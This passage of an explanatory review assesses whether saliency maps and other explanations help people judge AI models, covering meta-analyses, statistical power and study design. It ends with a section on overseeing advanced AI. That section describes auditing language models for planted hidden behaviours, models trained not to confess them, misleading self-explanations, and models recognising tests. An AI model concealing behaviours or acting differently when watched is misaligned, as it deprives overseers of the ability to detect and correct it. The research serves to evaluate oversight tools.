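| Maps did harm | 14 | 29.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a study can appear in more than one row. Sayres and colleagues' study of diabetic retinopathy appears in all three because maps helped doctors assess diseased eyes, made them worse at assessing healthy ones, and made no difference to their overall accuracy.

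Benefits were more common in AI-focused tasks than in image-focused ones. In Müller's list of individual studies, 21 of 32 AI-focused studies and 5 of 15 image-focused studies reported a benefit, as did both studies that combined the two kinds of task. The list codes 49 studies this way, not 47. Harm was about equally common in AI-focused studies (10 of 32) and image-focused ones (5 of 15).

The two kinds of task are less distinct than they appear from these figures. In one study, which Müller counted as image-focused, people saw part of a picture and said whether a word matched it. In another, which she counted as AI-focused, people saw a picture and accepted or rejected a classifier's label for it. She acknowledges that the two tasks have the same structure.

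Müller found that maps tend to help with the model's errors in AI-focused tasks, but only with its right answers in image-focused ones. The AI-focused result comes from several experiments, with exceptions such as Shen and Huang's. The evidence for the image-focused result is thinner, consisting of Sayres and colleagues' study and four others in which people learned to tell similar categories apart. Müller's own list classes two of those four as AI-focused.

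Müller warns against reading much into the percentages, because they show only that an outcome occurred, not how large or consistent it was. A study in which maps help in general but do harm in one condition counts once as a benefit and once as a harm. A study with many comparisons also has more chances to find an effect. If a team tests six attribution methods and none of them works, there is still up to about a 14% chance that at least one will appear significantly helpful.

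The studies also differ in their baselines, and at least ten of the 49 had no group that did the same task without maps. These include four from *HIVE*, Adebayo and colleagues' first study of dog classifiers, and both of Sun and colleagues' studies, one of which consisted of interviews. Nine of the ten count as reporting a benefit. Without these ten, 19 of the remaining 39 (49%) report a benefit. The overall result changes little, but AI-focused tasks lose some of their apparent advantage because most of the ten were AI-focused.

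### Averaging the effects

A meta-analysis averages the sizes of effects, giving more weight to more precise studies. Since studies use different tests, the analyst first converts each result into a standardized mean difference:

$$d = \frac{\text{average with explanations} - \text{average without}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If it is 11 percentage points, a $d$ of 0.5 means a gain of 5.5 points.

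No meta-analysis covers saliency maps alone, but two cover explanations of AI decisions more broadly. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, pooled the results of nine papers. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). Both compared people who had the AI's answer and an explanation with people who had no help, and with people who had only the answer. The table gives the average effects, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

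| | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with no help | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Compared with the answer alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

With a standard deviation of 11 points, an effect of 0.52 is a gain of nearly 6 points and an effect of 0.09 is a gain of 1 point. So people with explanations do clearly better than people without help, but nearly all of the improvement comes from seeing the AI's answer.

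Even that one point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias using criteria such as how researchers assigned people to groups or excluded them from the analysis. The average effect of adding an explanation was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns, and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07, with an interval that included zero.

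Effects can be large in both directions even when their average is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect of an explanation in a new study could plausibly lie between −0.59 and 0.74. With the same standard deviation, that range runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 8.

Neither analysis provides much evidence about heatmaps in particular. Only two of the nine papers in the 2022 analysis used images, and neither tested saliency maps. One tested explanations based on rules and examples, and the other showed people how certain the AI was. Haag grouped heatmaps with other ways of marking important inputs, such as scores for the columns of a table, and did not include "saliency" or "heatmap" in the search terms. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

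Haag also excluded experiments in which people predicted the model's answer, a kind of task in which Müller often found benefits. The result is most relevant to people who make decisions with an AI's advice. In such decisions, Nguyen and colleagues, using everyday photographs, and Jin and colleagues, studying brain tumours, also found that maps added little or nothing to the model's answer.

Few of the papers Haag reviewed described comparable experiments. After the first checks, 235 papers remained that tested a suitable kind of explanation on people and measured performance. Haag excluded 82 of these because they had no suitable control group, and another 47 because the same people worked under several conditions and could carry over what they had learned. Only 27 papers met all the criteria.

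### What the maps are compared with

Guessing is the easiest baseline to beat. *HIVE* used it in a task where people chose between four heatmaps for unnamed classes. Lu and colleagues (2021) showed people only parts of a picture, and people classified these more accurately when an attribution method had chosen the parts than when they were chosen at random. Müller considers both tests weak, and notes that performance with maps still did not exceed chance in some conditions of the studies that used guessing as the baseline.

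Some of the reader studies compare people who see both the map and the model's answer with people who have no help, which mixes the benefit of the map with that of the answer. Müller cites a breast-scan study by Jungmann and colleagues (2023), whose title credits "transparency and interpretability measures" with improving radiologists' performance. Maps alone did not make the radiologists more accurate; their accuracy improved only when they also saw the model's prediction and its confidence.

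A recent study of lung cancer detection has the same problem. Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, asked three radiologists to judge whether each of 912 CT images showed cancer, first without help and then with a Grad-CAM map. With the map, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 wrong images per radiologist to about one, and they needed about a quarter less time.

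Nady and colleagues attribute the improvement to the maps, but they describe no condition in which radiologists saw the model's answer without a map. The model alone scored 99.5% on a test set of 912 images, apparently the same images the radiologists judged. A radiologist who inferred the model's answer from the map and agreed with it would have improved nearly as much. The radiologists also saw every image twice, first without the map and then with it, so familiarity could explain some of the improvement in accuracy and speed. The test set came from only 24 patients, with 38 images each. If the radiologists judged those images, recognizing one patient's tumour could have corrected many answers.

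### How often the model is wrong

The share of model errors in a test determines how well people can do without thinking, since someone who always trusts a model that errs on 20% of the pictures scores 80%. Experimenters have chosen very different shares:

| Experiment | Pictures the model got wrong | Score for always trusting the model |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, brain tumours | 12% | 88% |
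| Djoumessi and colleagues, retinopathy | 25% | 75% |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, visual questions | 42% | 58% |
| Colin and colleagues, huskies and wolves | 50% | 50% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, ImageNet and dogs | 67% | 33% |

A score of 75% would therefore be worse than always trusting the model in the first of these experiments and impressive in the last. Experimenters have good reason to include many errors, since a realistic test of an accurate model might contain only two or three. But people may notice that the model is often wrong and become more suspicious of it than they would be at work.

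The share of pictures the classifier gets wrong can also determine whether maps appear to help or harm. In Yang and colleagues' 2021 experiment, maps produced a gain of 11 points on the classifier's errors and a loss of 6 points on its right answers. These effects would cancel out if the classifier were wrong on about 35% of the pictures, because 0.35 × 11 and 0.65 × 6 are both about 3.9. Two studies with error shares on either side of 35% could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if their participants behaved the same way.

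Readers can correct for this only if the researchers report accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers. Readers can then weight the two figures by how often their own model is right or wrong.

### Which pictures people see

The choice of pictures can change the result even when the share of errors stays the same. Ray and colleagues (2019) asked people to predict which image a model would pick and to rate the maps. According to Müller, in one of their studies maps helped only if participants rated them excellent. In another, good maps made no difference and bad ones did harm. A researcher who tested only pictures with clear, sensible maps could therefore find a benefit that disappears when users see the maps the method normally produces.

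The choice of pictures can also affect the results more than the maps do. Leemann and colleagues (2023) varied the quality of the maps for photographs of food, but the photographs' ambiguity had more influence on people's judgements of the classifier's answers. If the experimenter chooses a dozen pictures by hand, the peculiarities of those pictures can easily outweigh the effect being measured.

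Müller warns that researchers may also design a test to suit their own method. In about half of the publications she reviewed, the user study was an addition to a paper about a new technique. When studies compared ordinary saliency maps with extended versions or other kinds of explanation, the ordinary maps did worse 76% of the time.

### When the map contains the answer

Saliency maps help most when people are asked about what the maps display. In several experiments, maps helped people identify which areas of a picture had affected the model's answer. Müller finds this unsurprising, since the maps are meant to mark those areas. In her review, she still counts at least one of these experiments, by Sokol and Flach (2020), as showing a benefit, just as she does an experiment in which people used maps to uncover a fault.

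The overlap is less obvious when people predict the model's output. Zhao and Chan (2023) asked participants which object a detection model had found. The detector's heatmap should be brightest on that object, so participants can answer by naming whatever is highlighted. This is a useful test of whether the map is readable, but participants may still be unable to predict what the detector would do with another photograph.

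Withholding maps during the test, as Colin and colleagues did, solves the problem for experiments on prediction. It doesn't suit experiments on reliance, because people who use a model at work would see the map when they decide. For those experiments, researchers have to compare people who see only the model's answer with people who also see a map.

### Who takes part and what they do

At least 61.8% of the studies in Müller's review tested lay people, mostly recruited online. Another 16.2% gave no information about their participants, who were probably lay people too. Experts in the subject of the pictures took part in 8.8%.

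Using lay participants limits which pictures a study can use, as well as how far its results apply to professionals. Lay people can judge only pictures of familiar things, and 69.1% of the studies used general collections such as ImageNet. A person who can already see that a picture shows a teapot has little to gain from a saliency map of it. When researchers gave lay people harder pictures, such as similar dog breeds, many participants could not check what the map highlighted.

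The few experiments with experts don't suggest that studies of lay people have missed a large benefit. Richard and colleagues (2023) found that saliency maps made specialists who look for mines in sonar images slower but no more accurate. In Rainey and colleagues' study of X-rays, heatmaps lowered students' accuracy but didn't change that of qualified radiographers. Studies of lay people might therefore overstate the harm to professionals.

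Researchers also replace the decision people would really make with a simpler proxy task, such as predicting the AI's answer instead of judging the case. Buçinca and colleagues tested this substitution in *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems* (2020). In their decision task, people judged from photographs of meals whether the share of fat exceeded a threshold. In the proxy task, people predicted what the AI would decide.

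Schemmer and colleagues report that people doing the decision task were right 46.5% of the time without help, 68.0% with the AI's answer, and 74.0% with the answer and an explanation. The explanations either stated a rule or showed similar examples. The examples made people better at recognizing the AI's mistakes, but people preferred the rules and trusted them more, so a researcher who relied on their opinions would have chosen the rules.

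Buçinca and colleagues conclude that results from proxy tasks may not carry over to decisions. They didn't test saliency maps, but Müller's split between AI-focused and image-focused tasks is consistent with their warning. The warning doesn't apply to developers whose real task is to predict a classifier's answers.

### Missing statistics

Only 52.9% of the studies in Müller's review reported any statistical analysis of people's performance, including those that just said in words whether a difference was significant. Readers of the other 32 studies can't tell whether a difference in performance is more than chance.

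Missing statistics also keep studies out of meta-analyses, which need each group's average, size and standard deviation. Haag dropped eight papers because the standard deviation was missing and the researchers did not reply to emails. Schemmer and colleagues could use only nine of 33 relevant papers, partly for the same reason. In Müller's review, by contrast, a study without any statistics can still count as showing a benefit.

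### How many people a study needs

Many experiments are also too small to detect the effects they look for. To compare the averages of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the true difference between the groups and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's scores. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of reaching that threshold if the difference is real (its power).

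Alqaraawi and colleagues found a gap of 5.6 points between people with and without maps, with about 32 people on each side. Their p-value of 0.045 implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. Schemmer and colleagues list similar values, from 9.8 to 12.1 points, for people who had an AI's help in the two image experiments they included. The formula then gives

$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 121}{31.4} \approx 60$$

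The study would therefore have needed nearly twice as many people. With 32 in each group, its power was only about 52%. If the true gain was 5.6 points, about half of repeated runs of the experiment would show a significant benefit and the rest would not. Some of the mix of benefits and null results in Müller's review could arise this way, even if the studies don't really disagree.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 32 people in each group, a difference must be about 5.5 points or more to be significant. If the true gain from maps were 3 points, any significant result in their favour would be at least about 1.8 times the true gain. Alqaraawi and colleagues' result is only just above the threshold, so a replication would probably find a smaller gain.

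The numbers rise steeply for smaller effects:

| True gain | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 19 |
| 5.6 points | about 60 |
| 3 points | about 210 |
| 1 point | about 1,900 |

The last row corresponds to Haag's average effect of adding an explanation to an AI's answer. No experiment on saliency maps described so far comes close to that size. A null result from 30 people in each group is evidence against a gain of 10 points, but it is almost no evidence for or against a gain of one or two.

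Besides recruiting more people, a study can give each participant a longer test. Alqaraawi and colleagues' participants each judged 14 photographs. On a test that short, someone with a 58% chance of answering each question correctly will often score 45% or 70%, and luck alone produces a standard deviation of up to 13 points. Luck could therefore explain nearly all of the spread in that study's scores. If so, doubling the number of photographs would halve the number of people needed, as long as the participants stayed attentive.

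Testing whether maps help more with the model's errors than with its right answers takes far more people than testing whether they help at all, because a researcher has to compare two gains, each based on half of the questions. If the spread is mostly luck, it takes about four times as many people, or 240 in each group for a difference of 5.6 points. The pattern Müller found for right and wrong answers therefore rests largely on studies too small to test it individually.

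### A minimum design

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) describes an experiment with the three conditions needed to separate the effects of an answer and its explanation. People decided without AI, with its predictions, or with its predictions and explanations. The predictions tended to help, but the explanations added nothing specific. The experiment did not involve saliency maps, for which a fourth group with placebo maps would be useful:

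| Group | Model's answer | Map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | None |
| 2 | Yes | None |
| 3 | Yes | Real |
| 4 | Yes | Placebo |

The gain from the map is the difference between groups 2 and 3, and it reflects information about the model only if group 4 gains less. An experiment on predicting the model can omit group 1, and the other three groups could follow Colin and colleagues' sequence of teaching and testing.

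Researchers should assign people to groups at random and show every group the same pictures. They should draw the pictures at random from a named collection, sampling the model's right and wrong answers separately so that the test contains enough of each. They should report participants' accuracy on each kind, their overall accuracy weighted to match the model's error rate in use, and the scores a participant would get by always trusting the model and by never trusting it.

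The participants and the task should match the intended use as closely as the budget allows. If the maps are for radiologists, a test with lay people can at most help researchers choose which version to try on radiologists. If the maps are for finding faults, participants should say what each model relies on, and some of the models should have no faults so that the test also measures false alarms.

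Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should decide on the smallest gain that would matter and use it to calculate how many people they need. To detect a gain of 5.6 points with a standard deviation of 11, the four groups would need about 240 people in total. Publishing each group's size, average and standard deviation takes little work and would let others pool the results.

Nguyen and colleagues' experiment comes close to this design, but it had no group that worked without the model's answer. With 30 to 35 people in each group and 30 scored questions, it could reliably detect only gains of about six points or more.

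## What the results imply for human oversight of advanced AI

Most experiments so far have used models that give one answer at a time. Someone overseeing a more capable system, such as a language model that carries out long tasks for a company, has to predict what it will do in new situations, find faults its developers missed, and recognize when to overrule it. Researchers have tested how well people do each of these with saliency maps by asking them to predict a model's output, look for planted faults, and accept or reject its answers.

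### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out what human oversight must achieve for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for recruitment, credit checks and law enforcement, and AI in products such as medical devices. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The table sets the specific requirements, from the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, beside the closest outcome that researchers have tested:

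| Overseers must be able to | Closest outcome tested |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations | Predicting the model's output |
| Monitor it and detect anomalies and unexpected performance | Finding planted faults |
| Remain aware of a tendency to rely on it too much | Overreliance |
| Interpret its output correctly | Depends on the task |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Appropriate reliance |
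| Halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure | None |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example of what to take into account when interpreting an output. It doesn't require heatmaps or any other explanation, or a test of whether a tool improves people's decisions. A provider could supply Grad-CAM maps with a diagnostic system and present them as an oversight measure, even though image explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' study. A regulator might still ask for evidence, because the article requires effective oversight.

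The AI Act requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines how hard it would be to enforce such a duty and criticizes the Act's focus on providers for neglecting the system's design and context of use as causes of the bias. Awareness also may not change decisions. In Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiment, a warning about spurious signals did not lower the rating that people with SmoothGrad maps gave a faulty classifier.

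Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This safeguard doesn't depend on an explanation, but it works only if the two people don't make the same mistakes.

These rules do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the Act will cover systems already on the market by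 then only if their design later changes significantly, and that a separate rule applies to public authorities.

### People who read a language model's explanations

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences, which, unlike a heatmap, can describe what the model looked for as well as where. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the faithfulness of these explanations to the model is questionable, partly because a model may give a coherent but misleading reason to please the user.

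Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether self-explanations are useful all the same. Their 28 student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. In one example, the model had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. Participants then predicted its answer if someone first altered the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. The study used 50 starting questions with seven such follow-ups each. Participants saw only the model's answer to the starting question in one phase, and its explanation as well in the next.

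With explanations, participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth report no significance test. The gain amounts to about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, and if the predictions were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than 40% of the time. The human results give very little support to their conclusion that explanations help people predict the model. The rise in confidence is much larger, but the explanations always came in the second phase, when participants had already practised the task.

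Participants' written reasons suggest that explanations tended to help when they stated a rule that the model also applied to the follow-up question. In other cases, a persuasive detail led participants to abandon a correct prediction. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs and took it to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

### Results from model judges

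Hong and Roth also had two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, make the predictions. Explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 31 points on average and GPT-4.1's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. But the scoring differed, because the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose.

In one condition, GPT-3.5 answered 57% of the questions without explanations and 91% with them. Its accuracy over all questions rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had guessed at random on the questions it left unanswered, its overall gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33. The model judges were also poor substitutes for the participants. A judge's answers matched people's only about 60% of the time, and random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

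Hong and Roth's June 2026 study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, involved no human participants, but it includes the closest test of a text heatmap. Three small language models answered questions about passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. An attribution method called MExGen altered parts of each passage and recorded how the answer changed. The researchers then put the most important parts into a sentence, such as one naming the words the model relied on most. They compared these verbalized attributions with rationales that the models wrote themselves. The table gives the average gain in exactly correct predictions over 1,204 pairs of questions:

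| Explanation | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Most important word or phrase | −0.3 points |
| Most important sentence | 13.8 points |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 2.1 points |
| Model's justification after answering | 3.5 points |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 21.5 points |

Highlighting single words, as many text heatmaps do, did not help the predictor, but whole sentences from the same attribution method helped considerably. Rewriting the attributions in smoother language removed most of the benefit. An overseer who judged these explanations by how well they read could easily choose a less helpful one.

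Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from the information it gave about the passage. Reasoning by Llama-3-8B improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. So about three-quarters of the gain did not depend on the reasoning coming from the model being predicted.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found the same pattern with 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Five other models then predicted its answers for similar cases. Because there is less to gain when predictions are already good, the team divided the gain by the largest one possible:

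$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Each score is the share of the possible improvement in the predictors' accuracy that the explanations achieved, so a rise from 70% to 79%, or 9 of a possible 30 points, scores 30%. The 18 models' explanations scored between 11% and 37%. When the predictors instead received an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, they kept about nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining tenth is evidence that models can report something about themselves that an outsider can't infer. Overseers need this information most, because a fault peculiar to one model is unlikely to appear in another model's explanation.

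Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. With the men and women swapped, it swerved. An overseer who read only the first answer would have learned a principle that the model did not follow.

Mayne and colleagues stress that their results are averages from a setting where the models had no clear incentive to hide their reasoning. They leave open whether explanations are as informative when a model has such an incentive.

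### Searching a language model for hidden behaviour

In a 2025 planted-fault test by Anthropic, teams used different tools to search a language model for a hidden objective. One technique from that work makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Another gives it plain text to continue, with no conversation. Both may reveal things the model has learned to conceal when it answers as an assistant. But a search of a single model can't show which tools would work on others, and differences between the teams' results may reflect skill as well as tools.

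In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made that comparison possible by planting 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents that described it, then trained the models in one of two ways not to confess.

The auditor was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each target and finished with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, so the score ignores false accusations. Each tool had 16 runs on every target:

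| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text continuation, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts and collected the replies. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so the benefit came from using them on a large scale.

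The tools in this test most similar to saliency maps are those that read or alter a model's internal activations. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Two of the tools gave little benefit on any type of model.

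A tool can also help with a specific task even if it lowers average performance. Petri's transcripts lowered the auditor's overall success rate, but the auditor detected a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 17 without them.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools revealed useful evidence when tested separately but did not help the auditor, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. The auditor sometimes used a tool too little, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. People had similar trouble using the explanations in Chen and colleagues' income task.

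### Do the heatmap results carry over?

One reason to expect the saliency-map results to carry over to written explanations is that a convincing explanation of either kind can make a wrong answer more acceptable. Participants in Nguyen and colleagues' study found the wrong breed plausible when a map highlighted a dog's face. GPT-5.2's stated principle would have made its choice seem consistent to anyone who didn't see the second case. Students who read GPT-4's explanations became far more confident but hardly more accurate, so their own reports of whether the explanations helped would have been misleading.

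Developers of oversight tools need controlled tests that score accuracy. In *AuditBench*, an auditor uncovered a hidden behaviour in 22% of its runs with honesty steering and in 35.5% without it. Had the auditor been tested only with steering, the tool might have seemed useful.

There are also good reasons not to apply these results directly to the oversight of advanced AI. A heatmap is a weak tool because it shows only where in the input to look. An auditor can question a language model, vary the situation and sometimes inspect its training data. Highlighted words failed in Hong and Roth's June study, but that is little evidence about these other methods, and step-by-step reasoning did much better in the same test.

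Most participants in heatmap experiments were also lay people who spent a few minutes on an unfamiliar task, so the results may not apply to professional auditors, who know more and can work for weeks. This objection is weakened by the fact that the neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study, who were specialists, did not gain much from heatmaps.

A third objection is that a classifier only assigns labels, while an AI agent takes actions and can discuss them. Heatmap experiments may therefore understate how well people can oversee agents, because an agent's plans and messages give an overseer more to examine. They may also overstate it, because an agent could conceal its aims, whereas the wolf classifier did nothing to hide its use of snow. In *AuditBench*, hidden behaviours were harder to find in models trained not to confess them, even though that training was artificial.

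Finally, AI systems may read the explanations, which would make the limits of human attention matter less. These systems can examine thousands of examples, and in several experiments they extracted more from explanations than people did. But the AI auditor in *AuditBench* also failed to use evidence that its tools had revealed. A person still has to decide whether to believe the auditor's report, and a persuasive report could mislead her as a model's diagnosis can mislead a doctor.

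These objections weaken any prediction that a particular oversight tool will fail because heatmaps did, but the case for testing whether people or machines do the same work better with the tool than without it is just as strong.

### Long tasks without an answer key

An agent may take hundreds of actions to complete one task, so even a small error rate can lead to many mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of which is harmful, and an overseer recognizes harmful actions 90% of the time and wrongly objects to 5% of harmless ones. She would stop the agent unnecessarily about 50 times and still have a one-in-ten chance of missing the harmful action. If she could predict each step with 95% accuracy, and her errors were independent, she would predict 20 steps in a row correctly only 36% of the time. Some harm may also come from a combination of actions that each look harmless, and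 experiments on single pictures can't test whether people would notice it.

The other difficulty is scoring people's judgements. Researchers could do this for a bird or a tumour because they knew the answer, but there may be nobody who can tell in time whether an overseer should have accepted a new scientific argument or a large piece of software.

Experiments on prediction avoid this problem, because the correct answer is whatever the model does, and researchers can find that out by running it. But they can't safely run every situation that matters, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs of such recognition. Models can also answer the same question differently. For one of the models in their study, even a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalized gain of only 78%.

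Researchers can also check a tool's findings against faults they planted themselves, but the results depend on how they planted them. Text continuation with a helper model uncovered more than 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents. For behaviours learned from conversations, it did only modestly better than ordinary chat, and that advantage largely disappeared after the stronger training to stop models from confessing. A fault that arises accidentally in ordinary training may resemble neither kind, so a high score on planted faults is only indirect evidence that a tool would find it.
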